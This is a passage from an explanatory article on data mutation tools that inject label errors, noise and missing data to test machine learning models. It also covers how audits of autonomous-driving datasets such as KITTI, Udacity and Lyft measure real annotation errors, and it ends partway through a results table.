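# Data mutation tools for testing machine learning against data faults, and their use in autonomous driving

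## What data faults and data mutation are

Data mutation is the deliberate introduction of errors into the data of a machine learning system. Researchers use it to measure how much harm a given kind of error does to the system and to find out whether the system's tests would reveal it. These errors are data faults, such as a wrong label, a missing example or a noisy sensor reading. The technique descends from mutation testing, which software engineers developed in the 1970s to check the quality of their tests. It carries over to machine learning because a learned program gets most of its behaviour from data. *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adapted mutation testing to neural networks on this basis. Developers write a training program and collect data, but the decision logic emerges only in training, so both the program and the data are major sources of defects.

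### Learning from labelled images

A camera on a car captures an image of a cyclist in city traffic, and a human annotator records the answer the system should give, "cyclist". The image is the input and the recorded answer is its label. Supervised learning fits a model to many thousands of such pairs, called the training set. The model is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable values called weights. The training program feeds an image through the network, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for each image and usually goes through the whole set many times.

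This procedure doesn't check whether the labels are correct. If the annotator wrongly wrote "pedestrian", the program adjusts the weights towards "pedestrian" as strongly as it would for a correct label. A network with enough weights can even memorise wrong answers, so a high score on the training images is weak evidence that the model works. Developers therefore score the finished model on a test set, a separate collection of labelled images that they kept out of training.

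Image classification gives one label to a whole image, but a street scene contains many objects, and an autonomous car needs the position of each one. In object detection, the model outputs a class and a box for every object it finds, so annotators must draw a box around every object in the training images. They can choose the wrong class, leave out a box or put it in the wrong place.

Detection is one part of a perception system, the software between the sensors and the planner, which chooses the car's path and speed. *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, describes the usual design as a cascade in which the system detects objects, tracks each one over time, and predicts where it will move. If the detector misses a cyclist, the system doesn't track the cyclist or predict their path. Some newer designs train the software end to end, from sensor data to driving, so perception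 happens inside the network and has no separate output for a tester to inspect.

The sensors fail in different ways. Cameras supply colour and texture. LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their return, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means a surface about 30 metres away. Many such measurements form a cloud of 3D points. *AD²* (2026) reports that LiDAR leaves gaps between the scanned layers, detects dark or mirror-like objects poorly, and is sensitive to weather. Radar measures distance and speed and keeps working in bad weather. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), combining the sensors makes up for their individual weaknesses. Combining them also introduces a new kind of fault, because the camera and LiDAR data can be misaligned in position or time.

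### Where data faults enter and what forms they take

*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how such errors arise in the car industry. It derives 18 types of annotation error from interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes. The list leaves out anything that came up three times or fewer, so it records what practitioners often complain about and gives no error rates. Several of the 18, such as the lack of a feedback loop between reviewers and annotators, are weaknesses in the process that lead to data faults, not faults in the data itself.

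Some faults arise during data collection. Interviewees told Saeeda and colleagues that most datasets show sunny conditions and that models perform poorly in rain or at night. Sensors with mismatched clocks or positions place the same object in two spots. Annotators assign wrong classes, draw boxes badly and disagree with each other. The list of permitted classes can also cause faults. One interviewee had worked with a list from the United States that had no entry for trams. During preprocessing, when software converts, filters and merges the recordings, bugs can corrupt values, careless deletion can remove examples, and overlapping sources can produce duplicates.

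Operation is the last stage at which faults can enter. The model's weights are fixed by then, so a dirty lens or snowfall corrupts only the current input. Faults from earlier stages harm the model through training, but they can also be in the test set, where they distort the score developers use to judge the model.

A second way to sort data faults is by type. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (Whang, Roh and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes noisy data from missing data, and faults in the inputs from faults in the labels. Repetition should be added to these types. A car that waits at a red light records almost the same scene hundreds of times, and unless someone removes most of the repeated frames, that scene weighs hundreds of times as much in training as a scene the car passed once.

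*A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) defines two standard patterns of wrong labels. Under uniform noise, every wrong class is equally likely, so with error rate ε and *k* classes, each wrong class has probability ε/(*k* − 1). With five classes and an error rate of 10%, a truck is labelled "van" in 2.5% of cases and "pedestrian" in another 2.5%. Under class-dependent noise, one wrong class is more likely than any other, so that, for example, most mislabelled trucks are labelled "van". Class-dependent noise is closer to the confusion of cars, trucks and vans that an interviewee described to Saeeda and colleagues.

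Both patterns assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, not on the particular image. The same interviewee cast doubt on this by saying that annotators judge an object differently depending on its distance or shape. If so, real errors probably cluster in difficult images, such as one of a distant cyclist at dusk, and a tool that flips labels at random will spread errors too evenly.

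A dataset can be faulty even when every record in it is correct. This happens under distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differ from the data it was trained on. Distribution shift has two main forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a model trained on summer recordings may be given images of snow-covered cars, which it should still classify as cars. In label shift, the frequencies of the classes change but each class looks the same as before. For example, pedestrians might make up 1% of the objects in a set of motorway recordings and 20% of those in a city centre. Because pedestrians are rare in the motorway recordings, a model trained on them will tend to reject doubtful cases, which in the city are often real people. Moving a car to a new place usually causes both kinds of shift at once.

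Even small shifts in the data can lower a model's accuracy. *Smart Data Portfolios* (2025) recounts how Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and found that classifiers that scored well on the original set could be notably less accurate on the new, closely related one. Checking records one at a time will not expose this kind of fault because, as Panichella and Liem (2021) observe in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, no single data point shows whether it came from biased selection. To imitate the fault, a mutation operator (a rule for introducing a fault) has to work on the whole set. One such rule, in *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks* (2022), removes a share of the examples from classes that are already rarer than average.

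This definition of data faults excludes three related problems. Hardware faults, such as a flipped bit in a processor, corrupt the computation even when the data are sound, and *TensorFI* (2020), a tool that simulates them, assumes correct inputs. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model fail, often too slightly for a person to see. Poisoning is the same kind of attack on the training data, and Whang and colleagues distinguish it from dirty data by its malicious intent.

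### Mutation testing in ordinary software

A faulty program can pass all its tests if the tests are too weak. Mutation testing checks how well the tests detect errors. The tester makes many copies of the program, introduces one small error into each, and runs the tests again on every copy. Each altered copy is called a mutant. *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* (Jia and Harman, 2011) traces the idea to a 1971 student paper by Richard Lipton. Mutation testing became a field of research in the late 1970s, with work by Hamlet and by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*.

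Suppose a program applies the brakes if there is an obstacle ahead *and* the car is moving. A common mutation operator replaces "and" with "or" to create a mutant. In a test with an obstacle and a moving car, both versions brake. In a test with a clear road and a stationary car, neither does. The mutant survives both tests even though it would brake whenever the car is moving. By examining why it survived, the tester can identify the missing case, a clear road and a moving car. A test of that case kills the mutant because the mutant brakes and the original does not.

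The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of mutants that a test could kill. The denominator excludes equivalent mutants, which no test can kill because their changes do not affect the output for any input. No general procedure can identify all equivalent mutants, so when a mutant survives, a tester may not know whether the tests are inadequate or the mutant is equivalent.

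Even a perfect score supports only a limited conclusion. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) require that the program give the right output on all the test data, and that every non-equivalent program in a chosen neighbourhood give a different output on at least one test. If both conditions hold, the method aims to establish that the program is either correct or "pathological", meaning that no competent programmer who understood the task would have written it. The argument depends on the neighbourhood containing the mistakes people actually make. In practice, it also depends on the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests which catch simple errors also catch most complicated ones.

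### Testing the model or testing the test set

In machine learning, the planted error can go into the training data. For example, Ma and colleagues alter some labels and retrain, and the resulting model is the mutant. They run it on the test inputs that the original model classified correctly, and the test set kills the mutant if the mutant misclassifies at least one of them. As in ordinary mutation testing, they want to judge the test set.

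Other researchers alter data in much the same way to judge the model. *Machine Learning Data Suitability and Performance Testing Using Fault Injection Testing Framework* (2023) mutates laboratory measurements to compare how several models respond. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) does something similar with missing values, wrong labels and biased selection. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) list assessing tests and evaluating robustness as separate uses of mutation. The two uses are easy to confuse because the procedure can be identical.

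Suppose a developer changes the label of every tenth cyclist in a training set to "pedestrian" and retrains. The model trained on the original data, called the golden model, classifies 190 of 200 test images correctly. The faulty model, trained on the altered data, classifies the same 190 correctly. This result is good if the developer wanted to know whether the model withstands wrong labels, but bad if the developer wanted to know whether the test set would expose them, because the faulty model, or mutant, survived the tests.

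Now the developer adds 50 images of cyclists at dusk. The golden model classifies 40 of them correctly, and the faulty model gets 12 of those 40 wrong. Over the enlarged test set, the faulty model misclassifies 12 of the 230 images that the golden model gets right, or about 5%. Neither model has changed, but the improved test set no longer supports the claim of robustness. A finding that a model is robust to a fault therefore depends on the test set used. If the extra images had shown no difference either, the developer would have had better grounds for calling the model robust, though still no proof.

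The two uses also call for different amounts of damage to the data. Someone who studies robustness may well want to know what happens when half the labels are wrong. But a mutant with that much damage is nearly worthless for checking a test set, because almost any test set would kill it. Ma and colleagues discard mutants with too high an error rate for this reason.

Panichella and Liem object to calling this procedure mutation testing. In their view, the training data resemble a test suite, written in advance, that the training program is meant to satisfy. Changing a label therefore alters the tests, not the program, and comparing the resulting models shows only whether correct data yield a better model than faulty data. The objection is strong against studies that never state what they are evaluating, but weaker against Ma and colleagues, who keep the held-out test set fixed and check whether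 it reveals a difference between two trained models. Panichella and Liem themselves describe scoring a finished model as a second round of testing with its own test suite, and in that round the retrained model can reasonably count as an altered program.

Random choices during training complicate both uses, because two runs on identical data can produce models that disagree on some images. A single disagreement between the golden and the faulty model may therefore not be caused by the altered labels. Ahmed and colleagues train every model several times and calculate how often each test input exposes the mutant.

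The questions a study can answer depend on where the fault comes from and what the researchers measure afterwards. Audits of published driving datasets count existing errors, which shows how common they are but not how they affect a trained model. Researchers measure that effect by injecting faults of a chosen kind and amount, then retraining a classifier or a detector. To find out whether injected faults behave like natural ones, they compare mutants with models that contain documented real faults. They use recordings with artificial fog or a simulated sensor failure to test how a finished perception system handles bad input. Because a recording stays the same whatever the system outputs, testing whether the car would stop in time requires a simulator or a moving vehicle, where each output changes what the sensors pick up next. Investigations of road incidents examine harm that has already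 happened, though as Panichella and Liem point out, unsafe behaviour in a self-driving car need not come from the model alone. Safety standards set out what evidence a manufacturer should have before the car reaches the road, which affects how far any of these tests can be relied on as evidence of safety.

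## How mutation tools put faults into training data

A researcher could measure how wrong labels affect a classifier by writing a short script that changes some of them, retraining the model and comparing the scores. Mutation tools package this procedure and provide settings for the type and amount of the fault, so other researchers can repeat the experiment. The tools offer different faults and set the amount in different ways, so "30% label noise" in one tool can mean many times more wrong labels than in another. Some tools leave the training data unchanged and corrupt only the inputs to a trained model.

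### TensorFlow Data Mutator

TensorFlow Data Mutator (TF-DM) works on programs written in TensorFlow 2, a widely used library for building and training neural networks. Narayanan and Pattabiraman (2021) presented it in a short workshop paper, *TF-DM*, as a way to study how well a model withstands data faults. They noted that earlier mutation tools for machine learning had focused on improving test data.

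The *TensorFlow Data Mutator (TF-DM)* repository lists five fault types. Removal deletes training examples, repetition duplicates them, and shuffle changes their order. Noise addition, which has four variants, alters the inputs, while label errors alter the recorded answers. Users can add label errors at random or target them.

The user writes the fault type and an integer, the "amount", into a plain-text settings file in YAML format. The amount means something different for each fault type, so 10 for noise is not equivalent to 10 for removal. In an example from *NN-Ensemble*, the code for a later study, the user puts a ready-made file for 10% label errors in place and starts a script with the names of a dataset and a model. The example uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and VGG16, a common image classifier. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the setting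 affects about 5,000 labels. The researcher then trains the faulty model and compares it with the golden model. Chan, Narayanan and colleagues (2021) used such experiments in *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data* to study ensembles, which combine the answers of several models.

Narayanan and Pattabiraman evaluated TF-DM on six models and three datasets. The tool therefore isn't tied to one architecture, but the sample is too small to predict how faults in driving data would affect a different model. TF-DM was a side project in Narayanan's thesis, *Fault injection in Machine Learning applications* (2021), which is mainly about TensorFI, a pair of tools for hardware and software faults that she tried on 12 applications. TF-DM's public code shows little sign of upkeep. A copy of the repository from January 2025 records three commits, or saved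 changes, so anyone using the tool now will probably need to check it against current versions of TensorFlow.

### The operators of DeepMutation and DeepCrime

TF-DM's five fault types match the five data operators that Ma and colleagues defined for DeepMutation in 2018. Most of these imitate obvious accidents in collecting or handling data. The shuffle fault is less obvious because the order of the examples shouldn't matter in theory, but Ma and colleagues point out that training programs are often sensitive to it. Many programs reshuffle their data on every pass, which would cancel this fault.

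Each operator has a global form, which affects all classes, and a local form, which affects one kind of data. Ma and colleagues altered only 1% of the training data at a time and made ten global and ten local mutants per operator. The data operators alone therefore required up to 100 retrained networks for each original. They discarded mutants that misclassified more than 20% of the inputs that the original classified correctly. They intended the operators to produce mutants that differed enough from the original to separate a good test set from a poor one, not to simulate human mistakes.

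To check whether a better test set exposes more differences, *DeepMutation* compared 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images spread evenly over the classes with 1,000 drawn mostly from one class. Mutants made by altering the data or the training program misclassified 17.2% of the even set and 13.4% of the uneven one, so the better set did expose more. But some of the 17.2% probably comes from the randomness of training rather than the mutations, since the original network was right on only 78.3% of its test images. Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) object more generally in *DeepCrime* that DeepMutation's rule for killing a mutant ignores this randomness.

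DeepCrime takes its operators from faults that developers had actually reported. Humbatova and colleagues went through three published studies of faults in deep learning programs, which drew on the question site Stack Overflow, the code-hosting site GitHub and interviews. They dropped faults that crash the program, since any test would catch those, and proposed an operator to imitate each remaining one. For the interview material, two of them worked separately and agreed on 42 of 49 items before settling the rest in discussion. The result was 35 operators. DeepCrime implements 24, and five of these act on the training data:

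- **Change labels** takes one class, by default the most frequent, and gives a chosen percentage of its examples another label, selected at random.
- **Remove data** deletes the same percentage from every class.
- **Unbalance data** deletes examples only from classes that are already rarer than average.
- **Add noise** adds random values to a chosen percentage of the inputs, scaled to the natural spread of the data.
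- **Make classes overlap** copies examples from the largest class and labels the copies as the second largest.

Unlike an ordinary label error, the overlap operator leaves the correct record in the set. If it copies 600 car images and labels the copies "van", the network trains on 600 images that each have two contradictory labels. Two of the operators also require data with classes, which steering angles don't have. By default, DeepCrime sorts such values into three groups: those more than one standard deviation below zero, those more than one above it, and those in between.

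Fault reports show which mistakes developers make but seldom how large they are, so DeepCrime searches for a useful size for each one. It trains the original and the mutant 20 times each and compares the two sets of scores. The mutant counts as killed if the difference is statistically significant (p below 0.05) and large enough relative to the spread between runs (Cohen's *d* of at least 0.5). If repeated runs vary by only about a tenth of a percentage point, a drop smaller than that may be enough to kill the mutant.

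DeepCrime searches for a mutant just strong enough to detect, starting with the most extreme setting. If that mutant is killed, DeepCrime tries the midpoint of the range. It then searches the lower half if the new mutant is killed and the upper half if it survives, and stops when the remaining range is no wider than five percentage points. For label changes, the sequence might run 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 18.75%. Humbatova and colleagues call a mutant trivial if, on average, at least 90% of the inputs contribute to killing it. None of the data operators came close to that level.

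They tried the operators on five systems. They expected the training data to be the most sensitive test available, and the table gives the percentage of each operator's settings at which the training data could kill the mutant. A dash means the operator did not apply.

| Operator | Handwritten digits | Speaker recognition | Film ratings | Gaze direction | Steering angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
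| Change labels | 97 | 97 | 94 | 88 | 81 |
| Remove data | 97 | 94 | 94 | 75 | 87 |
| Unbalance data | 91 | 0 | 38 | 1 | 0 |
| Add noise | 56 | – | – | 50 | – |
| Make classes overlap | 75 | 97 | 94 | 0 | 97 |

A high value means that even a small amount of damage has a measurable effect. For the digits, changing about 3% of the labels in one class made a measurable difference. The steering model, which learned from 9,792 driving simulator images, needed about 19%. Unbalancing its data had no measurable effect at any setting, even when DeepCrime removed every example of the rarer steering angles. Those examples may still matter, because DeepCrime compares average errors, and situations that are rare in the data barely affect an average, however badly the model handles them.

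DeepCrime also bases its mutation score on the range of settings that a test set can detect. Suppose the training data can detect the removal of more than 5% of the examples, while the test set can detect only removals of more than 25%. The search covers settings up to 99%, so the test set's score is (99 − 25)/(99 − 5), or 0.79. A developer can read this as a sensitivity limit, which is more informative than a count of killed mutants.

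Other studies have used only the data operators. *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks* applied them to federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. All the parties run the same code, so a mistake that affects only some of them is much more likely to be in the data.

FIUL-Data, the framework in *Machine Learning Data Suitability and Performance Testing Using Fault Injection Testing Framework*, has a narrower design, with two mutators that it applies one at a time. One removes training records in steps of 10%, and the other reduces the number of records in a single class. Experiments with the first mutator leave the test data unchanged. On 876 chemistry measurements, one of the two models had an R² (the share of the variation in the test data that it explained) between 0.80 and 0.82 as the training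 set shrank. The other model's R² held steady until 60% of the training data had been removed, then fell to 0.74.

This suggests that much of the data was redundant, but the records weren't independent. Up to three compounds could derive from the same original, so deleting one might leave a closely related one in the training set. Frames from a driving recording aren't independent either. Removing half the frames of a car waiting at a red light has almost no effect, but removing the only recording of an overturned lorry could have a large one.

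### Wrong labels as a matrix

A label-error operator must specify how many labels to change and what to change them into. A transition matrix *T* records both. It has a row and a column for every class, and *T*(*i*, *j*) is the chance that an example of true class *i* carries the label *j*. Each row sums to 1. The diagonal entries *T*(*i*, *i*) are the chances of a correct label, so in a clean dataset they are all 1 and every other entry is 0.

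Under uniform noise with error rate ε, every diagonal entry is 1 − ε and all the other entries are equal. Class-dependent noise allows any values, provided the rows still add up to 1. A made-up example with three kinds of vehicle looks like this:

| True class | Labelled car | Labelled truck | Labelled van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Truck | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Van | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

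The effect on a dataset also depends on how common each class is. With 1,000 cars, 200 trucks and 100 vans, the expected number of "van" labels is 1,000 × 0.03 + 200 × 0.20 + 100 × 0.85 = 155. Only 85 of these belong to real vans. About 7.6% of all labels are wrong, but 45% of the "van" labels are wrong. A single overall noise rate does not show this concentration of errors, which would harm a network learning to recognise vans.

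Even uniform noise is ambiguous, because a tool can draw the new label either from all the classes or from all except the true one. GTSRB, a German traffic-sign dataset common in these experiments, has 39,209 training images in 43 classes. At 30% noise, a tool redraws about 11,763 labels. If the draw includes the true class, one redrawn label in 43 stays the same on average, so only 11,763 × 42/43 ≈ 11,489 labels change and the real noise rate is 29.3%.

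If a tool redraws a share ρ of the labels uniformly from all *k* classes, some labels keep their original value, so the error rate is ρ(*k* − 1)/*k*. A setting of 30% yields about 29% wrong labels with 43 classes, 27% with ten, and 15% with two, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". With two classes, a tool that always picks a different class therefore produces twice as many wrong labels at the same setting.

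How the wrong labels are distributed across classes matters more. In a class with 1,000 images and 30% noise, uniform noise leaves 700 images correctly labelled and assigns each of the 42 wrong labels to about seven images. The correct label outnumbers any single wrong one by 98 to 1, so a network that learns the general pattern can still find it. If all the errors go to one similar-looking sign, the ratio is only 7 to 3. A wrong label becomes as common as the correct one at 50% noise when the errors are concentrated this way, and at nearly 98% when they are uniform. A test with uniform noise may therefore make a model look more robust than it would be if annotators kept confusing the same two signs.

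DeepCrime's label operator changes only one row of the matrix. If the most frequent sign had 2,000 images, a setting of 30% would change 600 labels, or 1.5% of the whole dataset. Applying 30% to all 43 classes would change almost twenty times as many labels.

### Damaging the data a finished model receives

Some tools can also test a model that is already trained. Nurminen, Halvari and colleagues (2019) built dpEmu, described in *Software Framework for Data Fault Injection to Test Machine Learning Systems*, to put faults into training data, test data or both. The user first describes the structure of the data as a tree. For example, a set of handwritten digits is a series of images, each an array of 28 × 28 pixels. The user then attaches filters to parts of the tree, each with its own severity. One filter might add random noise and another delete each pixel with a probability of 0.3. Because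 the filters act on the data's structure rather than a particular file format, the framework also handles sound, text and time series. Users can also write their own filters.

A component called the Runner passes the data through the tree at each severity and runs every model on the result. One option keeps the training data clean while the test data remain faulty. With that option off, both are faulty, so a low score could be due to the faults in the training data or those in the test data. Comparing results with the option on and off helps separate the two causes.

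In dpEmu's main case study, Nurminen and colleagues compared four object detectors on 5,000 photographs with simulated blur, rain, snow or reduced resolution. To reduce the resolution, dpEmu divides the image into blocks of *k* × *k* pixels and gives every pixel in a block the value of the block's top-left pixel. All four detectors got worse as the damage increased. Their ranking did not change under blur, rain or snow, with Mask R-CNN the most accurate. When the resolution fell far enough, however, RetinaNet, which had been third, overtook both Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN. Nurminen and colleagues call these results tentative, but the results are a good reason not to choose a detector for a car by its accuracy on clean images alone. Much larger studies have since tested detectors in the same way on camera and LiDAR recordings.

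*JENGA* (Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann, 2021) presents Jenga, a tool that damages only the data that a trained model receives, mainly in tables. The researchers had seen how easily such faults arise. In one company, a programmer replaced missing ages with zero, and the model treated those people as toddlers. Jenga imitates missing, swapped and wrongly scaled values, among other errors. The user chooses a column and the fraction of rows to damage.

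Jenga can also select the rows at random, based on another column, or based on the value to be deleted. The last pattern also occurs in driving data. A LiDAR that loses weak echoes from dark surfaces leaves gaps where the signal would have been low, so deleting points at random would imitate this fault poorly.

Schelter and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a person has a high income. They removed between 1% and 99% of the values in one column at a time and repeated each test ten times. Removing the type of employer had almost no effect, while removing marital status did the most harm. They also tried three ways of filling the gaps, ranging from a fixed placeholder to a separate neural network that predicted the missing values, and none was best in every case. A model's tolerance of missing data therefore depends on which input is missing and on how the surrounding software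 fills the gap.

### Choices that change the result

An experiment involves random choices when the tool selects the records to damage and when training sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random generator, makes either choice repeatable. Jenga's ten repetitions damage different selections of records but use the same trained model, so their results vary only with the selection. DeepCrime trains 20 times, which captures the variation from training. A study that uses one seed for everything can't separate the effect of the fault from random variation.

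The way a tool applies a noise rate also affects how much the results vary between seeds. If it redraws exactly 11,763 traffic-sign labels, the number that actually change has a standard deviation of about 16. If it decides separately for each image with a probability of 0.3, the standard deviation is about 90. Both are small for a dataset of this size, but the same rate applied to a class with a few dozen images can produce noticeably different faults between seeds.

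Developers usually hold back part of the training data as a validation set, which they use to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. If the tool corrupts labels before this split, some validation labels will be wrong too. Suppose two traffic-sign models classify 95% and 90% of images correctly. On a validation set with 30% uniform label noise, they would score about 66.5% and 63.1%, provided their mistakes are unrelated to the wrong labels. The gap shrinks from 5 points to about 3.5, so chance is more likely to reverse the order. Corrupting the validation labels is realistic if the same annotators produced all the labels, while keeping them clean isolates the effect on training, so a paper should state which design it used.

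Removing data can also shorten training. Training programs usually make a fixed number of passes through the set, so a network with half the images gets half as many weight updates. Its score may fall because it saw less variety or because it trained for less time. DeepCrime has a separate operator that reduces the number of passes. On the steering model, 88% of that operator's settings were detectable with the training data, almost the same as the 87% for removing data, so training length clearly mattered for that model. An experiment on missing data should therefore keep the number of updates constant, or at least report it.

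FIUL-Data's rule of one fault at a time makes results easy to interpret, but real datasets contain several kinds of error at once. When a tool combines faults, the order in which it applies them can change the result. Suppose a tool mislabels 10% of 1,000 images and then duplicates the whole set. The dataset now has 100 images that appear twice with the same wrong label. If the tool duplicates first and then mislabels 10% of the 2,000 records, about 180 images have one right and one wrong label, and only about ten have two wrong ones. The overall error rate is 10% both times, but the two copies of a mislabeled image always agree in the first case and usually conflict in the second, so the network trains on different evidence.

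Combining faults also multiplies the number of experiments. Five fault types at three levels each require 15 experiments if the researcher injects them one at a time, and 1,023 if the researcher also tests every combination. At 20 trainings per experiment, the total rises from 300 to more than 20,000. Humbatova and colleagues ran 13,400 trainings for their mostly single-fault study, which was feasible because the models were small. But Nurminen and colleagues needed about five days on two graphics processors to train YOLOv3, the fourth detector in their comparison. Comparing one faulty version of it with the original by DeepCrime's standard of 20 runs each would take about 200 days on the same two processors.

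To avoid retraining, many researchers instead mutate a model after training by altering its weights. Humbatova and colleagues compared DeepCrime with DeepMutation++, which works this way, by measuring how much the mutation score rose when they replaced a weak test set with a strong one. On the steering model, DeepCrime's score rose from 0 to 0.77, while DeepMutation++'s rose from 0.191 to 0.198. The tools also calculate their scores differently, so the timing of mutation doesn't explain the whole gap.

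Recent work continues in both directions, with less attention to data. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) used DeepCrime to produce realistic faults but left out the operators that alter training data, because it studied faults in model design. *TensorMutation* (2026) uses machine learning to generate changes to a model's weights. Changing weights is useful for evaluating a test set with little compute. But a changed weight does not correspond to any particular mistake by an annotator, so a developer who wants to know how 5% wrong labels would affect a detector still has to inject them and retrain the detector.

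## Errors found in real driving datasets

Audits of published driving datasets offer some guidance on how many labels to damage, and which ones, when injecting faults. One audit found faults in 33% of the images in a dataset from the online school Udacity, and another found faults in 70% of the scenes in a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft. These percentages don't measure the share of labels that are wrong, because an image or scene is counted even if it has only one fault.

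### What the 33% and 70% figures count

The 33% figure comes from a blog post by Roboflow (2020), a company that builds computer vision tools for developers. Its staff checked the 15,000 images of Udacity Dataset 2 by hand and found problems in 4,986 of them. Annotators had missed thousands of vehicles, hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists. They had also drawn some boxes twice, made others far too large, and put some around nothing. They had left 217 images unlabelled, although these showed cars, trucks, street lights or pedestrians. The post doesn't explain what counted as a problem, and Roboflow has a commercial interest in the subject.

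The share of faulty labels must be estimated separately. The corrected version, Roboflow's *Udacity Self Driving Car Dataset* (2020), has 97,942 labels, or about 6.5 per image. If each of the 4,986 faulty images had only one fault, the faults would equal about 5% of the label count. The real share is probably higher, since some images had several. *The Fault in Our Data Stars* (Chan, Gujarati and colleagues) correctly cites the 33% as a share of images. But it injects faults into datasets with one label per image, where a 30% fault rate means that 30% of the labels are wrong, and the Udacity audit does not support a rate that high.

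Udacity told VentureBeat that it made the dataset purely for teaching, never called it complete, and had not worked on the project for three years. The audit is therefore weak evidence about the data that car companies use privately.

The 70% figure comes from *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022). The researchers searched all 46 scenes in the validation set of Lyft's Level 5 dataset and found errors in 32 (69.6%). Their summary for Stanford DAWN, *Finding Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022), rounds this up to "over 70%" and says that each of these scenes lacked at least one bounding box.

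A scene is a short recording with many objects, so even a low error rate per object can affect most scenes. If each scene contained 100 objects and annotators missed each one independently with a probability of 1.2%, about 70% of scenes would have at least one unlabeled object. Lyft's actual rate could be much higher, because Kang and colleagues found so many errors that they gave up counting them box by box.

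A full count of one 15-second scene from the Toyota Research Institute, a scene that had already failed an audit, showed that annotators had missed 24 objects entirely. Elsewhere in the institute's data, both the labelling company and the first internal audit overlooked a motorcycle close to the car. It was visible for less than a second in total because other vehicles hid it the rest of the time.

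### Counting errors box by box

KITTI, a set of street recordings from Germany, has been a benchmark since 2012, and several groups have relabelled parts of it. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) obtained new high-quality pedestrian annotations and found that at least 18% of the original ones were missing or inaccurate.

In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), researchers corrected the bounding boxes in 97 KITTI images by hand. They removed 41 of the 566 original boxes and added 430, so 45% of the boxes in the corrected set were new. Of the added boxes, 425 were for cars, mostly far away, largely hidden or cut off by the edge of the image. The removed boxes came mainly from two minor classes, "Misc" and "Tram".

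Not all of those 425 missing cars are clear mistakes. KITTI marks some areas as "Don't Care", where its annotators did not label individual objects, for example because they were too far away. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) therefore counts objects outside these areas separately, and varies the minimum height an object must have to be counted.

Whether an error counts as a missing box or a misplaced one also depends on a definition. Researchers compare two boxes by their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* treats an object as missing if its correct box has no match and an IoU of at most 0.1 with every original box. With a higher limit, some badly placed boxes would count as missing, so an audit can't supply a fixed ratio of missing to misplaced boxes for an injection tool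 to copy.

### The Warwick relabelling study

Researchers at the University of Warwick went further and measured how such errors affect detectors. Chan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets*, inspected KITTI and nuScenes, another public driving dataset, and sorted most of the errors into four kinds:

- a clearly visible vehicle has no box
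- a box contains no vehicle
- a box has the wrong size or position for its vehicle
- a box covers the estimated full size of a partly hidden vehicle, not just the visible part

The last kind counts as an error only under some labelling rules, since a planner may well need an object's full size. The researchers then relabelled KITTI MoSeg, a subset of 1,449 frames, three times. They merged cars and vans into one class, so the study can't show the effect of confusing the two.

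For the rule-based set (C1), a box had to be at least 15 pixels wide and high, and fit the visible part of the vehicle to within 3 pixels. Annotators had to add a box whenever they could see more than 20% of one side of a vehicle. For the full set (C2), one of the researchers labelled every vehicle they could identify, however small, with the same rules for fit. For the pruned set (C3), the annotator only deleted boxes: those with no vehicle, those with a completely hidden vehicle, and duplicates.

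Even with written rules, about 10% of the labels remained open to interpretation. Small vehicles caused much of this ambiguity. If a vehicle measures 15 by 15 pixels, a box that is 3 pixels too wide and 3 pixels too tall is within the permitted error but has 44% more area than the vehicle.

Of the 7,459 boxes in the original labels, 630 (8.4%) were invalid and were removed to make the pruned set of 6,829, although the study's running text gives 612 (8.2%). The full set, which covers the vehicles a person could identify, has 9,530 boxes. At most 6,829 of these can correspond to a valid original box, so the original labels missed at least 2,701 vehicles, or 28% of the full set. Invalid boxes made up 5.9% of the training labels and 12.6% of the test labels. The training labels missed at least 33% of identifiable vehicles, and the test labels missed at least 19%.

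Chan, Li and colleagues trained three detectors of different design on each version of the labels. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, YOLOv5 does both in one step, and DETR uses a transformer to predict the boxes directly. They scored all 12 trained networks against all four versions of the test labels with mAP50, which has a maximum of 1. This measure combines how many vehicles a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. A detection counts as right if its IoU with a labelled box is at least 0.5.

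| Network | Training labels | Original test labels | Pruned test labels | Full test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Original | 0.802 | 0.882 | 0.809 |
| Faster R-CNN | Pruned | 0.806 | 0.888 | 0.796 |
| Faster R-CNN | Full | 0.780 | 0.867 | 0.853 |
| YOLOv5 | Original | 0.799 | 0.861 | 0.753 |
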